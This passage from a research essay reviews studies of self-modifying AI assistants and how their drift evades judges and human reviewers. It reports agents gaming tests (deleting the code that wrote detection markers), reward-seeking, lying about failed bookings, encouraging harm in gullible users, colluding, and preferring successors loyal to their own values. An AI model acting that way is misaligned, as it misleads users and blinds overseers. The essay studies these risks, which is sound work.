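Later work has tried to improve how models judge their own answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes an extension called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements. The paper adds that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution. Other researchers have tried to make a model's different ways of scoring an answer agree. But an assistant can evaluate its judgements carefully, reach the same verdict with every scoring method, and still be wrong about Ines's evenings.

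A theoretical analysis helps explain both the gains and the danger. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If training fits this reward exactly, with no scaling factor, then for any two answers $y$ and $y'$

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = \left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}\right)^2$$

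where $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in round $t$. Each round squares the odds. Suppose the assistant can only accept or decline a client's call and starts out 60% likely to accept. It becomes 69% likely after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, without learning anything new about Ines. If accepting is right, an unreliable habit has become a dependable one. If she would regret the call, the assistant now makes the same mistake almost every time.

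*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed the scoring criteria. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas, and chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong ran this 60 times, using two wordings of the question about the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with no human feedback.

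The 60 resulting models all differed to some extent. Some claimed human-like feelings, one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China, and another wrote hyphenated word salad. One had learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. They all started from the same model, but with nothing outside the loop to correct them, chance differences between runs were enough to produce this variety. Zhong calls this a toy project, and results from a model this size are weak evidence of what a frontier model would do. Still, the experiment comes closer than most to the changing judge $J_t$, because the model that set the rewards was also the model being trained.

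Reward hacking can occur even when no model's weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model was prompted both to evaluate an essay and to revise it using the evaluator's feedback. People separately scored the essays by the same criteria, but the model never received their scores. The evaluator's scores diverged from the human ones, which the paper counts as reward hacking. Only the essay changed between rounds, so this is evidence about selecting outputs rather than successors. A successor that inherited the habits behind those essays would carry them into later work.

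Part of such a gap may be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour writing like its own. The essay experiment can't separate this from other errors. Zhong observed that, before any training, the model gave itself a 9 in 42 of the 71 cases where it named a single number. That doesn't establish self-preference either, because the model might have scored others just as highly. A proper test would have the judge rate equally good work by itself and by other writers. Ines's assistant is vulnerable to this bias because its variants are closely related to the judge. A judge built on an unrelated model could rescore the finalists, and any disagreement between the two judges would be a reason to ask Ines.

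### Comparing candidates side by side

Changing how the judge compares candidates can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for concerning behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, in two ways. One score measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass or fail on targets in which the researchers had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both scores by manufacturing alarming findings or reporting conclusions it had not established.

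They then had the judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, which proved harder to exploit. The training also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low, and in the best setup they made up half of it. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms held at 99.6. The auditor's investigations also became more realistic, although the training did not separately reward realism.

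In this case, many steps of optimisation against an automated judge produced real improvement. The researchers knew what they had hidden, which is an advantage that personal preferences don't offer. The design still carries over to Ines's assistant. The judge could compare each variant with the version she last approved, using the same morning's mail, and the tests could include some mornings when nothing needed changing. A variant that makes changes for show would then have fewer ways to win.

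### Models that aim at the judge

A model can exploit a judge without knowing that one exists. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately. Newer models do reason about how they will be graded. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls it reward-seeking when a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on that, and distinguishes this from reward hacking, which needs no such reasoning. A variant of Ines's assistant might consider inventing a hotel confirmation and decide against it only because she checks confirmations. That would be reward-seeking without reward hacking, and her review would find nothing wrong.

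Because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one often behave alike, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders:

1. Take two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a world in which the grader rewards a behaviour and users or developers want the opposite.
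3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

If $R_G$ is the rate of the behaviour when the grader supposedly rewards it, and $R_D$ the rate when the other party supposedly wants it, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_G}{1-R_G} - \log\frac{R_D}{1-R_D}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model's behaviour favours the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

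They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. $\Delta$ therefore rose from 0.7 to about 4.2 between the two versions. In 14 coding tests about neutral questions of programming style, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

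These versions of o3 are not the released product, and the invented documents had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The result also may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, thinks current models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking. The Olmo result suggests that this depends on how developers train them, but two model families are too few to show which part of the training matters.

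### Which traits selection favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that, in general, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected, and that how common the pattern was beforehand also matters. Suppose the odds that the installed assistant aims at the judge's score start at 1 to 999, and each night's selection multiplies them by 1.1. The probability is still under 2% at Ines's first checkpoint but reaches 23% at her second and 84% at her third, so a clean first review would be little evidence that the third will be clean.

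Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to replace invented multipliers like these with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, and presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently varied training even if it was rare beforehand.

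A small calculation shows why varied tests might matter. Suppose a narrow habit, such as adding cheerful notes to itineraries, multiplies its odds by 1.3 on nights when the judge tests travel, while aiming at the score multiplies its odds by 1.1 every night. If all thirty nights test travel, the habit's odds grow about 2,600-fold, against 17-fold for aiming at the score. If only three nights test travel, the habit's odds roughly double, while those for aiming at the score still grow 17-fold. But sincerely serving Ines also works every night, as long as the judge agrees with her. Varied tests therefore remove narrow habits, but only cases where serving her and aiming at the score conflict can favour one over the other.

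Most RL experiments reward individual answers, whereas Ines's assistant keeps or discards whole versions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the selection of whole instances, including a training loop that keeps instances whose actions earn a reward and drops the rest. The model represents the evaluator only by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If an automated test checks only whether an agent finished its task, finishing always earns the reward, so the test can't favour a variant that would have stopped to ask Ines about a double booking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking also apply to other motives that help a system get selected. In a system that replaces itself every night, one such motive would be to become the version that gets installed.

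Correcting a system with motives like these may achieve less than it appears to. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. If Ines objects to an invented hotel confirmation, a reward-seeking assistant may learn that she checks hotels and keep inventing restaurant bookings. She could look for this by comparing how it behaves on work it expects her to read with how it behaves on work it expects her to skip. Telling it which work she will read may not be enough, since Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised such tests and chose the answer they thought an evaluator wanted.

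## Experiments on AI agents that update themselves

Some experiments let an agent change its own code, memory, tools or weights and carry the changes into later work, as Ines's assistant does every night. One runs the whole cycle of generating, testing and keeping variants, and others measure what else changes while an agent gets better at its tasks. None of the experiments combines a real user, a judge that estimates what that user wants, and occasional human reviews.

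### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the fullest working version of the cycle. The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replace the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, and builds up an archive of agents. Each round has five steps:

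1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test attempts and propose an improvement.
3. Have it make that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Score the new agent on programming tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems to fix in real software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models inside the agents never changed, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file. These improvements also carried over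 to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so the system never got better at improving itself, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Ines's assistant is closer to the second system because it builds only on its current version, though it picks the highest-scoring of eight candidates.

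The Polyglot run also shows the pattern that Smith and Winkler's result predicts. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent, which had not been selected for its score, scored about 14% on both. The best agent was still much better than the original, but its gain was 16.5 points on the full benchmark, compared with 24 points on the search tasks.

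In another run, Zhang and colleagues set the system to stop its agents from faking tool use. The agents sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text, for example reporting that tests had passed when they had run none. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put markers in the log. The scoring code, which rated each agent from 0 to 2, treated any of those markers in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One variant reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions were to leave them alone. The faking continued, but the scoring code no longer detected it.

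Ines's selection rule would have installed that variant, because it had the highest score. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating more common when they left it visible. Hiding the code therefore reduces the cheating but doesn't eliminate it.

In all these runs, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed, so the experiment tests selection by a constant judge and does not test how the judge could change from $J_1$ to $J_{30}$. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole family line. A judge that did this would partly account for the successors a variant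 installs.

### What agents lose as they improve

Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in their agents, but they were selecting for programming skill in a closed environment. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether agents become less safe as they improve, looking separately at agents that change their weights, workflow, tools or memory.

**Weights.** In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and all of them did worse on safety tests than before the training. They repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the 7-billion-parameter models, testing every 10 steps, and safety declined gradually throughout. The self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues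 suspect that safety training is shallow and wears off easily. If so, almost any further training might have the same effect. The study compared each model only with its earlier self, so it can't show whether choosing its own problems made the decline worse.

The program AFlow rearranged the steps in an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, keeping whatever scored best on programming problems. The workflow began as a single step that wrote an answer and ended as a procedure that wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful one when the request was for malware.

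In one test of tool reuse, eight leading models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was a situation where careless use of that tool could do damage. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The test didn't include an agent that started the second task afresh, so it isn't clear how much of the unsafe behavior came from reusing tools. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt outside code containing hidden malicious instructions. The best model refused only 7% of the time, but this rose to 69% when its prompt told it to consider whether the code was safe.

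**Memory.** A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B completed three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved the strategies it learned. When given these notes, it refused barely half of a set of harmful requests, which it had almost always refused before. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written memories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each case received. In one example, the memories showed good feedback for reassurance and breathing exercises, and the agent offered the same to a user with a gunshot wound.

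Simple fixes recovered only part of what the agents had lost. The memory fix was an instruction to treat past cases as references rather than rules, and the workflow fix was a safety reminder at the combining step.

| What changed | Behaviour measured | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refuses harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past cases | Acts against the interests of the user or business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
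| Workflow | Refuses harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Most of these tests measure whether an agent keeps rules that apply to every user, such as refusing to write malware, not whether it keeps doing what one user wants. Ines's assistant could start writing malware on request and still run her calendar as she likes, or it could keep every rule and fill her evenings with client calls she doesn't want. The memory cases are closer to drift from what a user wants, because the agent sought good feedback at the expense of the people it was supposed to serve.

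Shao and colleagues also followed one customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, testing it with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. One run with ten questions at a time can't show how common this is, but it does show that drift can be too sudden for a reviewer to see coming, since a review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Ines's assistant could change in a similar way if she thanked it warmly for one late call on a day when she was glad of it.

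### How a few experiences can override training

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how quickly experience can undo a habit that developers trained into an AI agent. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but each agent saw a growing record of its past decisions and rewards.

The habit was to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. An agent lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and it gained 5.0 for a correct answer on a hard problem and 1.2 on an easy one. Using the tool therefore raised an agent's expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than 42 on an easy one. Han and colleagues gave the agents between zero and five easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. They trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool,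 one on pairs of better and worse answers and the other by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use at start | After five easy problems | Accuracy at start | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on answer pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

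The extra training helped at first, but the two trained versions lost more accuracy than the model without it and ended slightly below it. Accuracy also rose and fell between rounds, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

The agents were right to stop using the tool on easy problems, but they wrongly applied that lesson to hard problems, even though their record contained none. The result is therefore evidence about learning from unrepresentative experience more than about self-modification in general. Ines's assistant faces the same risk after a quiet August. If it learns from four weeks of routine mail that it rarely needs to ask her anything, it may not ask in September, when two clients want the same day.

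Han and colleagues also tested groups of eight agents. Each agent chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2, failure multiplied it by 0.8, and staying out left it unchanged, so an agent could expect to gain by colluding if it thought success more likely than not. Training against collusion made the agents collude less. Over three rounds, collusion then rose when two or four colluders were enough, and fell, often to almost nothing, when six or eight were needed. The effect of the training weakened when early attempts succeeded and grew stronger when they failed.

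In a second group experiment, some agents were assigned to bargain a number up and others to bargain it down over six rounds. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their roles, while agents trained to keep their roles rarely abandoned them in any round. This more encouraging result fits poorly with the paper's overall conclusion that current training offers little protection. In both the mathematics and collusion experiments, the researchers built in the reward for abandoning the trained behaviour. These experiments show that agents respond to such rewards, but they can't show how often the rewards occur in ordinary use.

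### An updating assistant and its unchanged twin

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives every updating agent a twin that never updates, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of self-modification from chance or from a harder set of tests. Its setting is also the closest to Ines's. The agent is a personal assistant with 89 files of a fictional user's mail, calendar, finances, health records and other data. It can rewrite its standing instructions, its way of handling memory or its reusable tools, but only one of these per run.

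The benchmark has 48 sequences, each with five tasks during which the agent may update itself and five tests with updates switched off. The researchers ran it with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. While it was updating, the agent received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but not on whether it had protected the user's privacy or asked before acting. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, this feedback was a proxy that left out attributes the user cares about.

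The updating agents completed 47.2% of the 720 tests, against 35.7% for their twins. They also broke a safety requirement in 316 tests. The twins broke none because Das and colleagues selected for that result, using an automated search that rewrote tests until it found ones the updating agent failed and the twin passed. They warn that these cases may not represent other runs.

The search also left a record of every version of a test that it tried, which gives a fairer comparison:

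| Result across 3,435 candidate tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Updating agent failed | 1,105 | 32% |
| Twin failed | 833 | 24% |
| Only the updating agent failed | 514 | 15% |
| Only the twin failed | 242 | 7% |

By this measure, updating raised the failure rate by about a third. Even that may be too high, because the search favoured tests that the updating agent was likely to fail. In the 242 cases in the last row, the updating agent passed a test that its twin failed, so some of the updates may have made it safer.

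Updates to tools led to the most failures in the final tests, at 56%, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid personal details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In other runs, a new rule beginning with "always" overrode an earlier safety instruction, or the agent's memory kept a fact but not the circumstances in which it applied.

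For example, Ines's assistant might learn to combine her calendar, insurance record and mail before a medical appointment. If it later sends all of it to an employer who asked only about her availability, it acts against her wishes and also breaks a general privacy rule. SEABENCH therefore comes closer to measuring drift from a user's preferences than tests of refusal do. But the researchers wrote the criteria and a language model applied them, so no real user judged the results. Each sequence also has only five updating tasks, too few to show whether the failure rate keeps rising over thirty nights or levels off after the first few.

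Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. The agent can call a faulty tool without any suspicious reasoning, so someone has to inspect the tool itself to find the fault.

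### Measuring drift as it happens

Running a twin doubles the work, and someone still has to judge the difference. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose an automatic alarm instead. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's latest response with its first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,d_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,d_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,d_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,d_{\text{distribution}}$$

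Each $d$ measures one kind of change, and the last compares the overall spread of recent responses with the original spread. The researchers fitted the weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 to a small set of examples that people had labelled as drift or not. The index is the first of three safeguards. The second checks explicit constraints, such as using valid code or not inventing facts, and the third estimates the risk that the next revision will lose earlier gains. The process stops if the limit on any of them is crossed.

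The researchers had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each:

| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The truthfulness tasks showed about five times as much drift per point of quality gained as the other two kinds of task. They also accounted for all 170 constraint violations, more than half of which were fabrications. The early cycles gave the best return in every domain, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

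The experiment included no run without the safeguards, so it doesn't show what they achieve or how much improvement they prevent. Sahoo and colleagues say only that an unprotected system would probably drift more. The model revised its answers in response to prompts and never changed its weights, so no successor was involved. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled to a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

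A bigger problem for Ines is that the index measures how much the text changes, not whether the assistant has drifted from what she wants. Suppose the assistant's message to a client switches from "I have accepted the call" to "I have declined the call". Only one word changes, so the four distances might be 0.02, 0.1, 0 and 0.05, which gives an index of 0.03. If the assistant instead turns a long paragraph into a list with the same content, the distances might be 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which gives an index of 0.46 and sets off the alarm. An index like this could help Ines decide which changes to look at, but it can't identify the ones she would mind.

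*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) offers another index and reports a 42% fall in task success among drifting systems, as well as drift that speeds up over time. Both results come from a simulation rather than from running agents, so they aren't evidence that either happens in practice.

### When a model chooses its own training data

Before most of these experiments, Pope predicted in an April 2023 research agenda, *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, that any mildly held preference or belief could grow stronger over many rounds as models shape their successors' training data. In Pope's example, a model with a slight bias against a group of people removes texts it finds implausible from the training data. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group, so the next model is more biased and removes still more.

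This effect could be strong. Suppose half of the assistant's training examples show Ines accepting evening calls and half show her declining them. Each night it keeps 90% of the acceptances and 80% of the refusals, then trains a successor that produces new examples in the same proportions. After thirty nights, 97% of the examples show her accepting. But if half of each night's training data comes from her original, unfiltered record, the share of acceptances settles at about 53%. Pope likewise recommends keeping a strong connection to human-written data.

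Evidence on the prediction is mixed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases if the way it learns from examples in its prompt is roughly Bayesian. In the paper's own experiments, which retrained the weights, some features of the language rose and fell over the generations instead of moving in one direction.

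*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) supports Pope more directly. Over repeated rounds of training on model-written text, a fairness gap in predicting people's occupations from their biographies generally widened before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. A reviewer who checked only the model's competence would have missed the problem in the early rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) states a contrary conclusion in its title, which means that repeating the finetuning has little further effect. If that holds for an assistant like Ines's, most of the change would come in the first round, and thirty nights would be little worse than one.

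Amplification therefore happens in some settings but not in all. The experiments on model-written text also test only part of the prediction, because a model that trains on whatever it writes passes on its tendencies by accident. Pope was also concerned with models that select or rewrite their data. The models in Zhong's sixty self-rewarding runs did make such choices, and the runs ended in sixty different models. These results suggest that the direction of the drift can be as hard to predict as its size.

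### Asking a model which successor it would build

In all of these experiments, drift is a side effect. A model might also favour a successor that shares its own values, and researchers have tested for this by asking models what they would choose. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in which the model is designing its successor. The model can choose a successor that adopts the goals in its developers' specification, or one that is loyal to the model's own values but appears to evaluators to follow the specification.

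This is one of 4,174 questions about risky situations, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. The table gives results for the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, before any training as an assistant:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
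|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% |

The good examples also reduced misaligned choices on questions that had no matching stories, from 40% to 6%. Much of this effect remained after the models were later trained as assistants. These figures cover whole sets of questions, so they don't measure how often the models chose a disloyal successor.

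These results show that a model's predictions about what an AI assistant would do depend heavily on the text about AI it was trained on. That could matter for a system that builds successors, particularly if it also chooses their training text. But picking an answer to a question is much weaker evidence than installing a successor. The answer had no consequences, and the misaligned option openly described deceiving evaluators, so a model might reject it because of the deception and still prefer a successor with its own values.

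The question also leaves out the most likely problem for Ines, which is that her assistant could choose the loyal option every time and still drift because its estimate of what she wants is wrong. A more informative test would offer a model several unlabeled working variants, some closer to its own known leanings and others closer to a user's past choices, and record which one it installs.

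## Evidence on what human reviewers catch and how users' preferences shift

At a checkpoint, the user can correct only what she notices and manages to convey. Her ability to do either is limited even when she knows exactly what she wants, and over several months the assistant may also change what she wants.

### How much a monthly choice conveys

Suppose that on the thirtieth night the assistant shows Ines all eight variants and installs the one she picks. Her choice conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and it conveys that much only if the assistant thought all eight equally likely beforehand. If the assistant was already 90% sure which one she would pick and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven, her choice conveys about 0.75 bits on average. A yes or no to a single version conveys at most one bit. On the other twenty-nine nights the judge picks from eight variants without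 her, and those choices add up to as many as 87 bits.

Three bits can separate eight hypotheses about Ines, provided each hypothesis would lead her to pick a different variant. Separating half a million hypotheses would take nineteen ideal yes-or-no answers, or at least seven of her monthly choices.

If all eight variants share a fault, her choice among them gives no information about it. If the winner on night nineteen began accepting client calls without asking first, the later variants probably inherited the habit, so she would get it whichever one she picked. Adding last month's approved version to the list would let her reject the whole month's changes at once.

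These limits apply only to the choice itself. If Ines says she regrets the client calls but not the school's, she conveys far more than three bits and can rule out a hypothesis that none of the eight variants would have tested. She can only do this if she has noticed the problem.

### When wrong work wins approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes mistakes harder to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training against a reward model. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

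The training barely improved correctness, but approval rose and the reviewers made more mistakes:

| Task | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

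In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. The reviewers who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the result.

The programming result has a fairly clear explanation. In a pilot study, reviewers typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a reviewer wrote. One passed all of its reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its failure was easy to spot.

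This matters a great deal for how much a verdict conveys. If a reviewer with error rate $p$ is equally likely to err in either direction, a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At the programmers' original error rate that is about 0.10 bits, and after the training it is about 0.005. A checkpoint would need roughly twenty verdicts to provide the information that one provided before.

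A later re-examination gives reason to doubt the size of these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

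Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, yet the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, which also seems to depend on the model or the prompting. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, but they found that the code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

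The table therefore probably overstates how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about training in which the judge lacks the facts it needs. Ines's assistant could easily have this problem, because its judge predicts her rating of an evening call from the booking and the summary, and may have no record of whether she later regretted the call. Adding her regrets to the record might help more than a longer review, just as restoring the passages helped more than any change to the reviewers could have.

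### Approving without looking

A reviewer can have a high accuracy rate without catching any bad variants. If nine variants in ten are sound, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 90% of the time. One who reads carefully with the programmers' original error rate is right only about 69% of the time, but catches most of the bad variants. Ines's record of correct approvals is therefore weak evidence of how well she reviews. A better measure is the share of bad variants she stops, which someone could estimate by occasionally adding a variant with a known fault to her review.

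Ines has approved the assistant five times, which may make her more lenient toward it for two reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys psychological research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. People also tend to persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it. A blind comparison between versions would reduce the effect of knowing which one she approved.

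Another model can help with the reading. The SEABENCH monitor caught most of a self-updating assistant's harmful outputs, which Ines could hardly do in an hour. But nobody had trained that assistant to hide its faults. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI help for reviewers has not tested that help on subtle, misleading errors. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding faults that researchers planted, but it did little better than chance on the errors of their trained model.

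### Models that treat susceptible users differently

The model usually knows nothing about paid reviewers, which gives them a protection that Ines lacks. An assistant that knows its user can learn what works on that particular user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. In each round, the current model talked with users simulated by language models, then trained on the conversations they rated best and worst. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and almost always behaved well.

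Within a few rounds, the model learned to do whatever users rewarded. In one setting, a user asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

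Not every user would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. In the most diluted version, only 2% of users would rate such encouragement well. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

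Repairs had mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training mix, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering conversations.** A second model removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lying, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

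The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Their argument requires only a few real people to react this way, which the 2% result makes easier to accept. Chandna and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the study, consider the risk from user feedback real and say it has already appeared in commercial products, the best-known example being GPT-4o's period of flattering users. Their criticism of the earlier experiment concerned feedback from hired raters, which they consider importantly different from feedback from users.

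Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for models tailored to one person. Ines's assistant has no other users to target, but it could learn which of her moods to exploit. Suppose that in one exchange in fifty she is so tired that she'll agree to anything, and the assistant takes advantage of her only then. If she reads 60 randomly chosen exchanges at her review, she has a 70% chance of seeing at least one of these. If she recognises a bad exchange only 52% of the time, as the programmers did after training, her chance of catching one falls to about 47%. A summary of how the month went on average would almost certainly not reveal these exchanges.

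### Why a penalised signal tells a reviewer less

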